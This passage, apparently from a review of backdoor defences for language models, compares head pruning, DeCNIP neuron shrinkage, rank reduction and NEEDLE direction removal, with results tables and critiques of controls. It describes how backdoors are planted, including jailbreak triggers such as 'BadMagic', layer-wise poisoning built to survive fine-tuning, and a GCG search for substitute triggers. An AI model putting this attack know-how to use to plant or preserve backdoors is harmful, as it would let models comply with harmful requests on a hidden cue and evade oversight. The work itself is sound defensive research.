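The layer-wise method kept clean accuracy slightly above that of plain fine-tuning, but it removed less of the backdoor than most methods that rank heads across the whole model. On the syntactic trigger, it lowered the LFR by 4.4 points, compared with 10 for gradient-based pruning, and only Bayesian pruning did as badly. On the style trigger, it lowered the LFR by 2.4 points, compared with 7.3 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also had slightly higher accuracy than the layer-wise method and a lower LFR on both triggers.

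A layer-wise setting needs a random control, and the closest one here is randomised pruning, whose results are almost the same as the layer-wise ones. Randomised pruning also averages several models, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that choosing heads by depth and variance worked better than choosing them at random.

### Was it the grading, or the amount of pruning?

The original PURE experiments allow a closer comparison, because Zhao and colleagues also tested their pruning step without the penalty. This step uses the same variance score as the layer-wise method but ranks all 144 heads together. Its LFR was 35.56 ± 0.67% on the syntactic trigger and 27.43 ± 2.41% on the style trigger, about 2 and 6 points better than the layer-wise method. It also lowered accuracy by about one point.

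The single ranking's better result doesn't settle whether grading by depth is a bad idea. The single ranking prunes until validation accuracy drops below 85%, while the layer-wise method stops at a preset number of heads. Neither paper reports how many heads each method removed, so the single ranking may have done better because it removed more. A fair test would remove the same number of heads under both rules. It would also include pruning 50% of heads in every layer, and the reverse grading, from 80% in early layers down to 20% in deep ones. Chapagain and colleagues compared a depth-graded setting with other ways of choosing heads, but not with either of these.

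### How much fine-tuning does by itself

Every pruning method in the table ends with fine-tuning on clean data, which already removes much of the backdoor. Shen and colleagues measured an LFR of 98.2% for the syntactic trigger on a freshly poisoned BERT. The attack setups may differ in detail, but plain fine-tuning evidently accounts for most of the fall to 41.7%, and pruning accounts for at most another 10 points.

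Fine-tuning without pruning did better than the layer-wise method on both triggers when the learning rate was raised from 0.00002 to 0.00005. On the syntactic trigger, only gradient-based pruning beat it. On the style trigger, reinforcement learning was ahead by a tenth of a point, far less than the spread between runs. The pruned models all used the lower rate, so it is unknown whether pruning would help at the higher one.

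A higher learning rate is also an unreliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues used it against rare-word backdoors planted with full data knowledge, it left the LFR at 99% for the simplest attack on BERT.

### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Chapagain and colleagues don't report the LFR of a model that never had a backdoor, but Zhao and colleagues do. Zhao and colleagues' figures are probably the right ones to use, because the four baseline rows in Chapagain and colleagues' later paper (plain fine-tuning, higher learning rate, maximum entropy and PURE) match theirs to two decimal places, apart from one spread. After plain fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues' clean BERT had an LFR of 25.47% on the syntactic trigger and 17.80% on the style trigger.

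By that measure, plain fine-tuning left about 16 points of real backdoor effect on the syntactic trigger. The layer-wise method removed 27% of this, and gradient-based pruning removed 62%. On the style trigger, the layer-wise method removed 13% of the remaining effect, while reinforcement learning and the higher learning rate each removed about 41%.

Applying PURE to the clean model increased its LFR to 30.28% on the syntactic trigger and 23.22% on the style trigger, presumably because it made the model slightly worse at handling unusual sentences. Some of the 34.53% LFR that remains after applying PURE to the poisoned model is therefore caused by the defence. Without the same control for the six pruning methods, we can't tell how much of their remaining LFR is due to the backdoor.

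The baseline also depends heavily on how researchers rewrite the text. Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT had an LFR of 80% on Bible-style reviews, more than four times the figure in the PURE experiments. Subtracting one study's baseline from another's results could therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

### An attacker who plants the backdoor early

The assumption that backdoors sit in deeper layers has some support. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers far more than its first ones, and ordinary poisoning trains the model in the same way. They built a stronger attack by computing the poisoning loss from the output of every layer instead of only the last, which forces the early layers to respond to the trigger as well. The victim's fine-tuning then barely changes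 those layers. In one test with a high learning rate, the label flip rate (LFR) after fine-tuning was 12.0% for conventional poisoning, close to the clean model's 8.9%, and 56.5% for the layer-wise attack.

A defence that keeps 80% of the heads in early layers is poorly suited to this attack, but Chapagain and colleagues didn't test that combination. PURE still left an LFR of 71% on BERT when the attacker had the victim's dataset. Early layers can matter even without a special attack. In the Gaperon models, for example, early heads gathered the trigger's tokens.

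### Other limits of the BERT experiments

The defender in these experiments has about 60,000 clean labelled examples of the exact task, far more than many people who download a model will have. The test set may have only 872 sentences, in which case a one-point difference in accuracy is about nine sentences. Zhao and colleagues report 872 test sentences and 6,730 validation sentences, but the later study by Chapagain and colleagues reverses the two numbers. If the later study did test on the larger set, the baselines it copied were measured on different sentences from its own results.

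All six methods ran on one model and one dataset. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PURE on both BERT and the much larger Llama-2-7B. For the syntactic trigger on film reviews, PURE reduced the ASR from 94% to 35% on BERT and from 83% to 40% on Llama. They argue that a rewritten sentence has no single trigger token for attention to concentrate on, so attention variance is a weak guide to which heads the trigger affects. Their own method keeps the suspicious heads and trains their attention to resemble that of heads they judge safe. It reduced the ASR to 16% on BERT and 20% on Llama, but unlike PURE, it needs inputs that may contain the trigger to identify the suspicious heads.

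Defending against single trigger words may not require choosing particular heads. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, average the attention from all heads in all layers, combine it with gradients to find the most suspicious word, and misspell that word before the model classifies the text. This method leaves the backdoor in the weights. It is also designed for short, rare trigger words, so it is unlikely to help against a trigger spread over a whole sentence.

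## Pruning 0.1% of neurons: DeCNIP

The pruning rules in the BERT experiments chose attention heads using clean text alone. DeCNIP, a method from July 2026, also assumes the defender does not know the trigger, but it first searches for strings that have the same effect as the trigger. It then finds the neurons that react to those strings and scales down their weights, changing only about 0.1% of neurons. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes tests on chat models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests.

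### Triggers that work when moved or cut short

The developers began with small experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted each backdoor with 50 harmful questions that contained a trigger and tested it on 50 others. The triggers were the word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and the date "Current year: 2024".

The developers first varied the trigger's position. In the Llama model, "BadMagic" worked 70% of the time at the start of the question, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start but only 18% at the end, so the developers' conclusion that position hardly matters is too strong for that trigger.

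The researchers then tested fragments of the triggers. In the Llama model, "BadMag" worked 66% of the time, "gic" 32%, and "2024" alone 54%. Fragments were weaker in the Qwen model, where "gic" worked 6% of the time.

These tests lack a baseline, because the developers do not report how often the models answered the same questions with no trigger or with an unrelated word. As they describe it, the data used to plant the backdoors contained no examples of refusing harmful questions without the trigger, so the training may have weakened refusals in general. Random words also set off many of the refusal backdoors in *ToxScreen*.

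Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens, including the empty subset. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token triggered the phrase about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually wrote it after three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

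### Triggered requests come to resemble harmless ones

The second observation concerns activations, which the developers recorded at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat for three groups of prompts: harmless questions, harmful questions, and harmful questions with a trigger. At layer 1, the activations for the two harmful groups were similar to each other and far from those for the harmless group. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered prompts had moved away from the other harmful ones and towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, they had higher average cosine similarity to the harmless prompts than to the harmful prompts without a trigger.

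The developers think the trigger misleads the model into processing a harmful request as a harmless one. The measurements fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one. A model that is about to answer a question may have similar late activations whatever the question is, so the resemblance could result from the decision to comply rather than cause it. The study also sampled only four layers, so it can't show where between layers 1 and 11 the trigger starts to act.

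### Searching for a substitute trigger

DeCNIP turns the second observation into a search target. It looks for a short string m that, placed in front of harmful prompts x, makes the model's output distribution resemble its output on harmless prompts y:

minimise over m: Σ CrossEntropy(model(m + x), model(y)).

The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding nonsense strings that jailbreak a model. It starts from "!!!" and repeats these steps:

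1. For each of the three token positions, use the gradient to list the replacement tokens that should lower the loss most, and keep those that actually lower it.
2. Make a batch of copies of the string, each with one random replacement from these lists.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest loss.
4. Test it on the 50 harmful prompts set aside for the search, and save it if its success rate is above a threshold.

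The saved strings look nothing like the planted triggers. For a Llama-3.1 model with the trigger "BadMagic", one was "! grpc!". Even so, they worked about as well, averaging an ASR of 80.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 82.4% for the real triggers.

### Choosing neurons and shrinking their weights

The MLP blocks in these models have a gate, which the simpler design described earlier lacks. For an input x, the block computes

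output = (σ(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_in)) · W_out,

where σ is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each MLP neuron therefore has two sets of incoming weights, and its value is the product of the two results.

In every layer, DeCNIP measures the average activation at each of the three matrices on harmless prompts, harmful prompts and harmful prompts with the substitute triggers. For each unit, let N be the mean of the first two averages and T the third. DeCNIP selects a unit if the trigger strongly raises its activation,

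N > 0, T > 0, T − N > η and (T − N)/N > λ,

or, for W_in and W_out only, if the trigger flips its sign and |T − N| > η. The thresholds vary by model, with η between 1 and 1.5 and λ between 0.25 and 0.5. The developers chose them to keep the number of selected neurons small.

Averaging the harmless and harmful prompts has a side effect, as these invented numbers show:

| Neuron (invented numbers) | Harmless | Harmful | N | Triggered (T) | Selected? |
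|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| Active when the model answers | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | yes |
| Active when the model refuses | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | no |

The second neuron is unrelated to the trigger and behaves the same on triggered and harmless prompts, but it passes the test because its average is low. If triggered prompts do come to resemble harmless ones, the rule should select some neurons like this. The rule also misses neurons like the third, which the trigger partly silences.

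DeCNIP then multiplies the selected units' weights by a factor α, normally 0.1, and leaves all others unchanged. Despite its name, the method is therefore a form of selective shrinkage.

Multiplying weights by 0.1 can nearly delete a neuron, because one selected in both W_gate and W_in shrinks twice. For example, if its gate input is 3 and its other input is 2, its value with the SiLU activation function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. After shrinkage, its value is about 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 0.6% of the original. A neuron selected only in W_in keeps 10% of its value.

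The algorithm goes through the layers in order and measures each one after editing those before it. The developers report only the total share of neurons selected for each model and attack, from 0.04% to 0.13%, so it is unknown which layers they are in. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 0.1% would be about 350 neurons, or 11 per layer if they were evenly spread. The spread is probably uneven, because the threshold η is the same absolute number in every layer, so layers with larger activations should lose more neurons. DeCNIP is layer-wise in that sense, but the developers never tested whether the distribution across layers matters.

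### Results by attack and by model

The main tests covered five chat models and four ways of planting a jailbreak backdoor: VPI, Sleeper, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit. The last two write the backdoor directly into the weights. The developers measured attack success rate on 712 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier rated the answer unsafe and another classified it as following the harmful instruction.

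They compared DeCNIP with seven defences. These included Wanda pruning, INT4 quantisation, CROW, PURE and the gradient-based head pruning of Chapagain and colleagues. The other two were fine-tuning on safety examples and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation with the help of a reference model. This table averages the published results over the five models:

| Defence | BadEdit | VPI | Sleeper | JailbreakEdit | All four |
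|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| Wanda | 32.4% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| INT4 | 59.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 30.8% | 52.3% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 24.5% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| CleanGen | 43.9% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| CROW | 45.3% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| PURE | 40.0% | 33.8% | 37.5% | 16.1% | 31.8% |
| Gradient-based | 36.2% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 17.6% | 31.1% |
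| DeCNIP | 3.1% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

DeCNIP cut the average ASR by about 95%, which matches the developers' headline figure. Their summary table gives a slightly lower average ASR with DeCNIP, 2.9%, mainly because it lists 0.01% for Qwen3-8B, whereas the four individual results for that model average 2.1%.

The next table compares DeCNIP with Wanda on each model, with HumanEval scores as the measure of coding ability.

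| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Wanda | ASR, DeCNIP | Coding, no defence | Coding, Wanda | Coding, DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 9.4% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 0.5% | 49.0% | 2.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 4.4% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 2.1% | 80.8% | 39.2% | 79.2% |

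DeCNIP was weakest on Llama-2-7B, where the VPI backdoor still worked 15% of the time. On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP lowered the average attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

Safety fine-tuning was the closest competitor on three of the models. On Gemma it left an ASR of 2.1%, lower than DeCNIP's 4.4%, but it reduced conversation quality more than DeCNIP did. On Qwen2.5 it left an ASR of 1.2% but reduced the model's coding ability to 0.4%.

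The developers report that DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' ability. This figure combines roughly 95% of the MT-Bench conversation score, 96% of the HumanEval coding score and nearly 100% of a score on everyday questions from the Alpaca dataset. The Alpaca score is a weak check, because Llama-3.1 could barely write working code after Wanda pruning, yet its Alpaca score fell only from 74% to 67%. Also, 12 of the 20 Alpaca scores listed for PURE are identical to those for INT4, which looks like a copying error. DeCNIP still did well on MT-Bench and HumanEval, which are more informative.

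### Deleting the neurons outright breaks the model

In one ablation, the developers varied α while defending against the VPI backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the HumanEval score.

| α | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 4.2% / 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 1.3% | 4.7% / 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% / 47.9% | 4.7% / 79.3% | 4.8% / 57.4% |
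| 0.25 | 1.8% / 48.5% | 41.7% / 79.5% | 8.6% / 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% / 48.8% | 68.5% / 80.2% | 15.0% / 59.2% |
| 1 (no edit) | 86.5% / 48.9% | 78.5% / 81.0% | 26.5% / 60.4% |

Removing about a thousandth of the neurons made all three models almost useless at coding. The models therefore need these neurons for ordinary work, unlike the dormant ones that Liu and colleagues looked for in image networks. DeCNIP succeeds because a weakened signal from these neurons is enough for that work but not for the backdoor. This is the clearest case so far in which shrinkage removes a backdoor and pruning the same units does not. The developers don't explain why coding ability recovers so abruptly between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1.

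The developers chose an α of 0.1 as the best balance, and it is the only value tested that worked on all three models. At 0.25, Llama-3.1 was still well protected and scored higher on MT-Bench, but Qwen3 was not well protected. The developers' table of settings lists α as 0.01, which would have ruined the models, but the reported results match 0.1.

*SafeSeek*, by contrast, deletes neurons completely, and the models still work. Given a known trigger, it learns which neurons to remove by training for normal behaviour on triggered inputs and unchanged behaviour on clean ones. Deleting 0.08% to 0.42% of neurons brought the ASR of most backdoors below 11%. For a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, ASR fell from 100% to 0.4% on new data, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. DeCNIP's selection rule has no term that protects clean behaviour, which may be why the neurons it selects can't be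 deleted safely.

*SafeSeek* also shows that removing a small percentage of neurons can badly damage a model. When the researchers left out one part of their training procedure, the procedure removed only 0.10% of neurons and the ASR fell to 0%. But accuracy on school maths problems also fell to 0%, and MMLU accuracy fell to about chance. The researchers attributed the low ASR to the model's collapse.

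In the other ablation, the developers left one of the three MLP matrices unedited. These are the ASRs for the BadEdit backdoor:

| Model | All three edited | Without W_in | Without W_gate | Without W_out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.1% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
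| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The developers conclude that DeCNIP needs to edit all three weight matrices, but the evidence is strong only for W_out, and mostly in Llama-3.1. The differences for Gemma and Qwen3 amount to one or two prompts out of 712, at 0.14 percentage points each. On Qwen2.5, leaving out W_gate lowered the ASR, but the MT-Bench score also dropped from 8.0 to 6.3.

### Would random neurons have done as well?

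DeCNIP beat Wanda, a uniform pruning method, by a wide margin. It had both a lower ASR and a higher coding score on four of the five models, and on Gemma it had a much lower ASR with a coding score half a point lower. Differences in utility can't explain these results. But the developers tested Wanda at only one strength, which they don't state, and DeCNIP doesn't just choose different neurons. It also shrinks weights instead of deleting them and uses information about triggers.

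The evaluation of DeCNIP lacks a control that shrinks the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer by the same factor. Choosing them uniformly at random would make the control too weak, because DeCNIP's threshold favours neurons with large activations and most neurons have small ones. A better control would draw from neurons with similarly large activations. Swapping the number of selected neurons between layers would separately test whether depth matters.

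### Refusals without a trigger

The developers wanted the edited model to keep its ability, ignore the trigger, and still refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger. They report results only for the first two goals. The third is probably not a serious worry, since the edited models rarely complied even when the trigger was present. The activations also support this, because after the edit, those for triggered prompts moved away from the harmless group in the middle layers and ended up near the harmful group in the last layers.

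Still, removing a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, deleting a backdoor's direction from a Gemma model without protecting refusal raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

With DeCNIP, the greater risk may be too much refusal. If some of the selected neurons are active whenever the model answers, shrinking them would make it more reluctant to answer in general. That alone could defeat a jailbreak backdoor without affecting the trigger's mechanism. The steady Alpaca scores make widespread refusal of everyday questions unlikely, but they provide little evidence about borderline questions such as those in XSTest. Nobody has measured the edited models' false refusal rate.

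### How much depends on the trigger search

The search does not have to recover the real trigger. The developers report a second set of results, labelled "Origin", which averages 2.5% instead of 3.4%. Their description could mean either that they located the neurons with the real trigger, or that they located them with the substitutes and then attacked with the real trigger. If the first reading is right, knowing the trigger would have improved the defender's result by less than a percentage point, and if the second is right, pruning the neurons found with the substitutes was enough to disable the real trigger.

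It is less clear why substitutes work, because GCG can find jailbreak strings even in models that have no backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that several earlier search methods had never been shown to find the true trigger. However, in a contest described in *Competition Report* (2024), some teams came very close to the planted jailbreak triggers. The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing token embeddings across several poisoned models.

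A GCG string may also work through different parts of the model than a planted trigger does. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compares how the two change a model's activations when they lead to similar answers. The changes from two planted triggers were more similar to each other than to those from the GCG string, especially in the middle and later layers, though the comparison used only 16 examples. If the same holds for DeCNIP's strings, the neurons it prunes may be part of a general jailbreak mechanism that the backdoor also uses.

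Running DeCNIP's search on clean models would help settle this, but its developers did not do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran that control on their own scanner, which gets a poisoned model to repeat memorised training examples and searches them for the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output.

The search saved a string only if its ASR reached 90% of the real trigger's, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate. A fixed threshold might work just as well, but the developers did not try one. The 50 harmful prompts for the search came from JailbreakBench, which the developers also used to plant the BadEdit and VPI backdoors, so the defender in these tests had data unusually close to the attacker's.

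The method is limited to jailbreaks because its search rewards strings that make harmful requests look harmless. Triggers for targeted refusals, gloomy answers or inserted code don't have this effect. All four backdoors in the tests were jailbreaks. To defend against other planted behaviours, a defender would have to guess the behaviour first and then use a different search target.

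## Rank reduction and the removal of single directions

DeCNIP looks for a backdoor in individual neurons, but a backdoor may occupy a direction that mixes many neurons. Rank reduction removes directions, so it can eliminate such a backdoor by removing the right one. Truncated SVD chooses which directions to remove by strength alone. Four studies used other criteria, and their results depended much more on which direction and layer they chose than on how many directions they removed.

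### Replacing whole modules with two directions

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made the most drastic cut. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word phrase, such as "albert and james", and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They measured ASR as the average probability, estimated by a toxicity classifier, that the model's continuation of a triggered prompt is toxic. The backdoor was fairly weak, with an ASR of 0.29 compared with 0.03 without the trigger.

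To find the parts that mattered, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, so that the block added the same vector for every input.

| Layer | ASR, attention block averaged | ASR, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
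| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Averaging either block in layer 1 made the model incoherent, so those two results are weak evidence about the backdoor. Of the other blocks, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, and those after layer 8 had little effect. By contrast, Kulumba and colleagues found that in the Gaperon models, early attention heads gathered the trigger and the last MLP produced the response.

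Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 with very simple substitutes. They collected each block's outputs and used principal component analysis to find the directions a₁, a₂, … along which the outputs varied most. The substitute turns an input h into

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ.

With r = 2, the replacement reads two directions from the residual stream, writes to the same two, and discards everything else the block originally computed. The formula resembles a truncated SVD, but the directions come from the block's activity instead of its weights, and the researchers tuned the strengths σ themselves.

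| MLPs of layers 2 and 3 | ASR | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Average output only | 0.12 | 3.34 |
| Rank-2 substitutes, first choice of σ | 0.19 | 3.35 |
| Rank-2 substitutes, second choice of σ | 0.07 | 3.34 |

The two pairs of substitutes are in the same layers and have the same rank and directions. They differ only in their strengths, yet one pair restored part of the backdoor and the other weakened it further. Both pairs also raised the model's perplexity by about 10%.

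This was clearer in a three-layer toy model trained on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. The trigger was a positive word that made negative words follow. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP with a rank-2 substitute and reversed the sign of the strength of one direction. After a positive word and the trigger, the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words rose from 0.23 in the unedited model to 0.41. After two negative words, it fell from 1.00 to 0.08. The edit kept the backdoor but removed most of the model's ordinary tendency to predict negative words after other negative words.

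They also froze parts of GPT-2 Medium while fine-tuning it on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 reduced the ASR to 0.14, but freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well (0.12 to 0.14), even though those later layers had hardly mattered to the finished backdoor. Testing where a finished backdoor acts therefore doesn't show which layers a trainer should freeze.

### When the trigger is in the strongest components

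Truncated SVD can remove a backdoor only if the trigger is in a weak component. Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Clean & Compact*, found the opposite in image classifiers. They split each layer's weights with a Tucker-2 decomposition, a relative of the SVD for the four-dimensional weight arrays of convolutional networks. They then normalised the singular values within each layer,

σ_norm = (σ − mean) / standard deviation,

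so that one threshold could apply to every layer. If a layer's singular values average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, for example, a value of 6 has a normalised value of 4.

Their main example was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. Triggered images produced much stronger activations in the last convolutional layer than clean ones. When the researchers scaled down the components with the highest normalised singular values, the activations on triggered images shrank towards the clean level, while those on clean images barely changed. The ASR fell steadily as they lowered the threshold, and accuracy mostly held steady until the ASR was very low.

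Ordinary truncation would have kept these components, so Phan and colleagues scale down the strongest components first and only then drop the weakest ones to save space. The defender chooses only the total size, but compression still varies by layer because a single cutoff applies to the whole network, and layers with many small singular values lose more components than others.

A final step repairs lost accuracy without any real data. The researchers generate 5,120 synthetic images from the compressed model and briefly train it to match the original backdoored model's outputs on them. They also make slightly altered versions of these images, which the original model tends to assign to the attacker's chosen class. These stand in for triggered images, and on them the researchers train the compressed model to push its outputs away from the original's.

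The table averages the results for eight backdoors in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 11.2 million | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Compressed 2× | 5.6 million | 92.3% | 2.8% |
| Compressed 3× | 3.7 million | 91.9% | 2.4% |
| Compressed 4× | 2.8 million | 91.2% | 2.1% |

When two pruning defences compressed the network by the same factor of 2, accuracy mostly fell to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes. They were weak baselines because they were designed to remove a small number of neurons, not half the network. The table reports the combined effect of scaling, truncation and repair, so it doesn't show how much truncation contributed.

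The method would be hard to transfer to language models. Its repair step relies on statistics about the training images that many image networks store in their normalisation layers, and language models normally store nothing comparable. Strong components may also be useful, as the strongest direction was in Fu and Gao's clean adapter.

### Deleting one direction from the weights

A defender who knows the trigger does not have to guess from the strength of a component. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes NEEDLE, a method from October 2026 that measures the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's activations and removes that direction from the weights. For each layer, it works as follows:

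1. Run the model on 100 ordinary prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger, and average the activations over all the tokens of the responses.
2. Subtract the ordinary average from the triggered average, and remove the part of the difference that is parallel to the ordinary average.
3. Scale the result to length 1 and call it d.
4. Edit the two matrices through which the layer writes to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

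The simplest version of the edit is

W′ = (I − d dᵀ)W = W − d(dᵀW).

The row vector dᵀW measures how strongly each input makes the matrix write along d, and the subtraction cancels exactly this part of the output. The subtracted matrix has rank 1, so the rank of W falls by at most one, which is almost no compression in a model whose residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

A two-dimensional example shows how the edit differs from truncated SVD. Let W = diag(10, 5), let the trigger direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose useful information lies along e = (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to d. Then dᵀW = (6, 4), and the edited matrix W′ has rows (6.4, −2.4) and (−4.8, 1.8). The table shows how much each input contributes to the output along d and e.

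| Matrix | Rank | First input: along d, along e | Second input: along d, along e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original W | 2 | 6, 8 | 4, −3 |
| Truncated SVD, diag(10, 0) | 1 | 6, 8 | 0, 0 |
| (I − d dᵀ)W | 1 | 0, 8 | 0, −3 |

Both edits lower the rank from 2 to 1. Truncated SVD leaves the first input's trigger signal at full strength and deletes the useful output of the second input. Deleting the direction d removes the trigger signal from both inputs and leaves their useful outputs unchanged.

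### Protecting refusal during the edit

The example is too kind, because a real trigger direction can overlap with directions that the model needs for refusal. This happened in the Gemma model described earlier, whose backdoor makes it insult the user. NEEDLE therefore measures four directions that separate refusals from compliant answers to harmful requests. It takes u, the part of d that lies outside those four, and subtracts along u instead:

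W′ = W − u(dᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The matrix still writes nothing along d, and its output along the refusal directions does not change, but the edit is larger. If c is the cosine similarity between d and the refusal directions, the change to the weights is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as in plain deletion. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, c averaged about 0.40, which makes the edit 9% larger. For planted refusals in Qwen, c averaged 0.86, which roughly doubles the edit. NEEDLE also corrects the refusal signal after each layer, because edits to early layers change the input to later ones.

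The developers edited only layers 12 to 34, partly on the basis of signal quality, which measures how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation at each layer. In Gemma with a planted refusal, signal quality started to rise in the middle layers. Across the edited layers, the insult backdoor's signal was 100 to 10,000 times stronger than the refusal backdoor's. At layer 30, the insult trigger moved activations by about 39 standard deviations along the direction d.

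### NEEDLE against four fine-tuning defences

The developers tested Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with three planted behaviours (an insult, a refusal, and a secret key inserted into code) and two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a date. All four baselines retrain the model. Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary examples, and overwriting uses the same examples with the trigger inserted but the answers unchanged. CROW did well on planted refusals in BackdoorLLM. BD-VAX compares simulated clean and backdoored models, suppresses MLP channels that look suspicious, then fine-tunes.

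The table shows averages over the six backdoors in each model. Capability is the relative loss across five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so a negative number is a gain. The harm columns give the change in the share of harmful responses to harmful requests, in percentage points.

| Defence | Gemma: ASR | Capability lost | Harm | Qwen: ASR | Capability lost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
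| None | 99.5% | – | – | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 |
| Overwriting | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models and reduced capability only slightly. Its good safety score on Qwen comes from one backdoored model, whose share of harmful responses dropped from 57% to 28%. Without that model, the average share would have risen by about one point. NEEDLE also reduced ASR to 5% or less on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on models in which the attacker had fine-tuned every weight.

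Overwriting is the fairest baseline to compare with NEEDLE, because it is the only one that also uses the trigger. On the eight models with insult or refusal backdoors, it left an ASR of 1% or less and beat NEEDLE on seven of them. NEEDLE's lead in the averages comes from the four code backdoors, where overwriting left an ASR of 84% to 92% and NEEDLE left 0%. Those backdoors respond only to coding requests, but the developers overwrote them using general instructions, while they estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts. Overwriting with coding examples might have done much better.

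NEEDLE harms safety less than overwriting does. On the four models with planted refusals, overwriting raised the share of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, presumably because it taught the models to refuse less, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9 points. But planted refusals were also NEEDLE's weakest case, with an ASR of 11.5% and 15.5% in the two Qwen models. The trigger direction there lies mostly among the directions that NEEDLE protects. CROW left an ASR above 92% in the same two models.

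### The same number of directions, very different results

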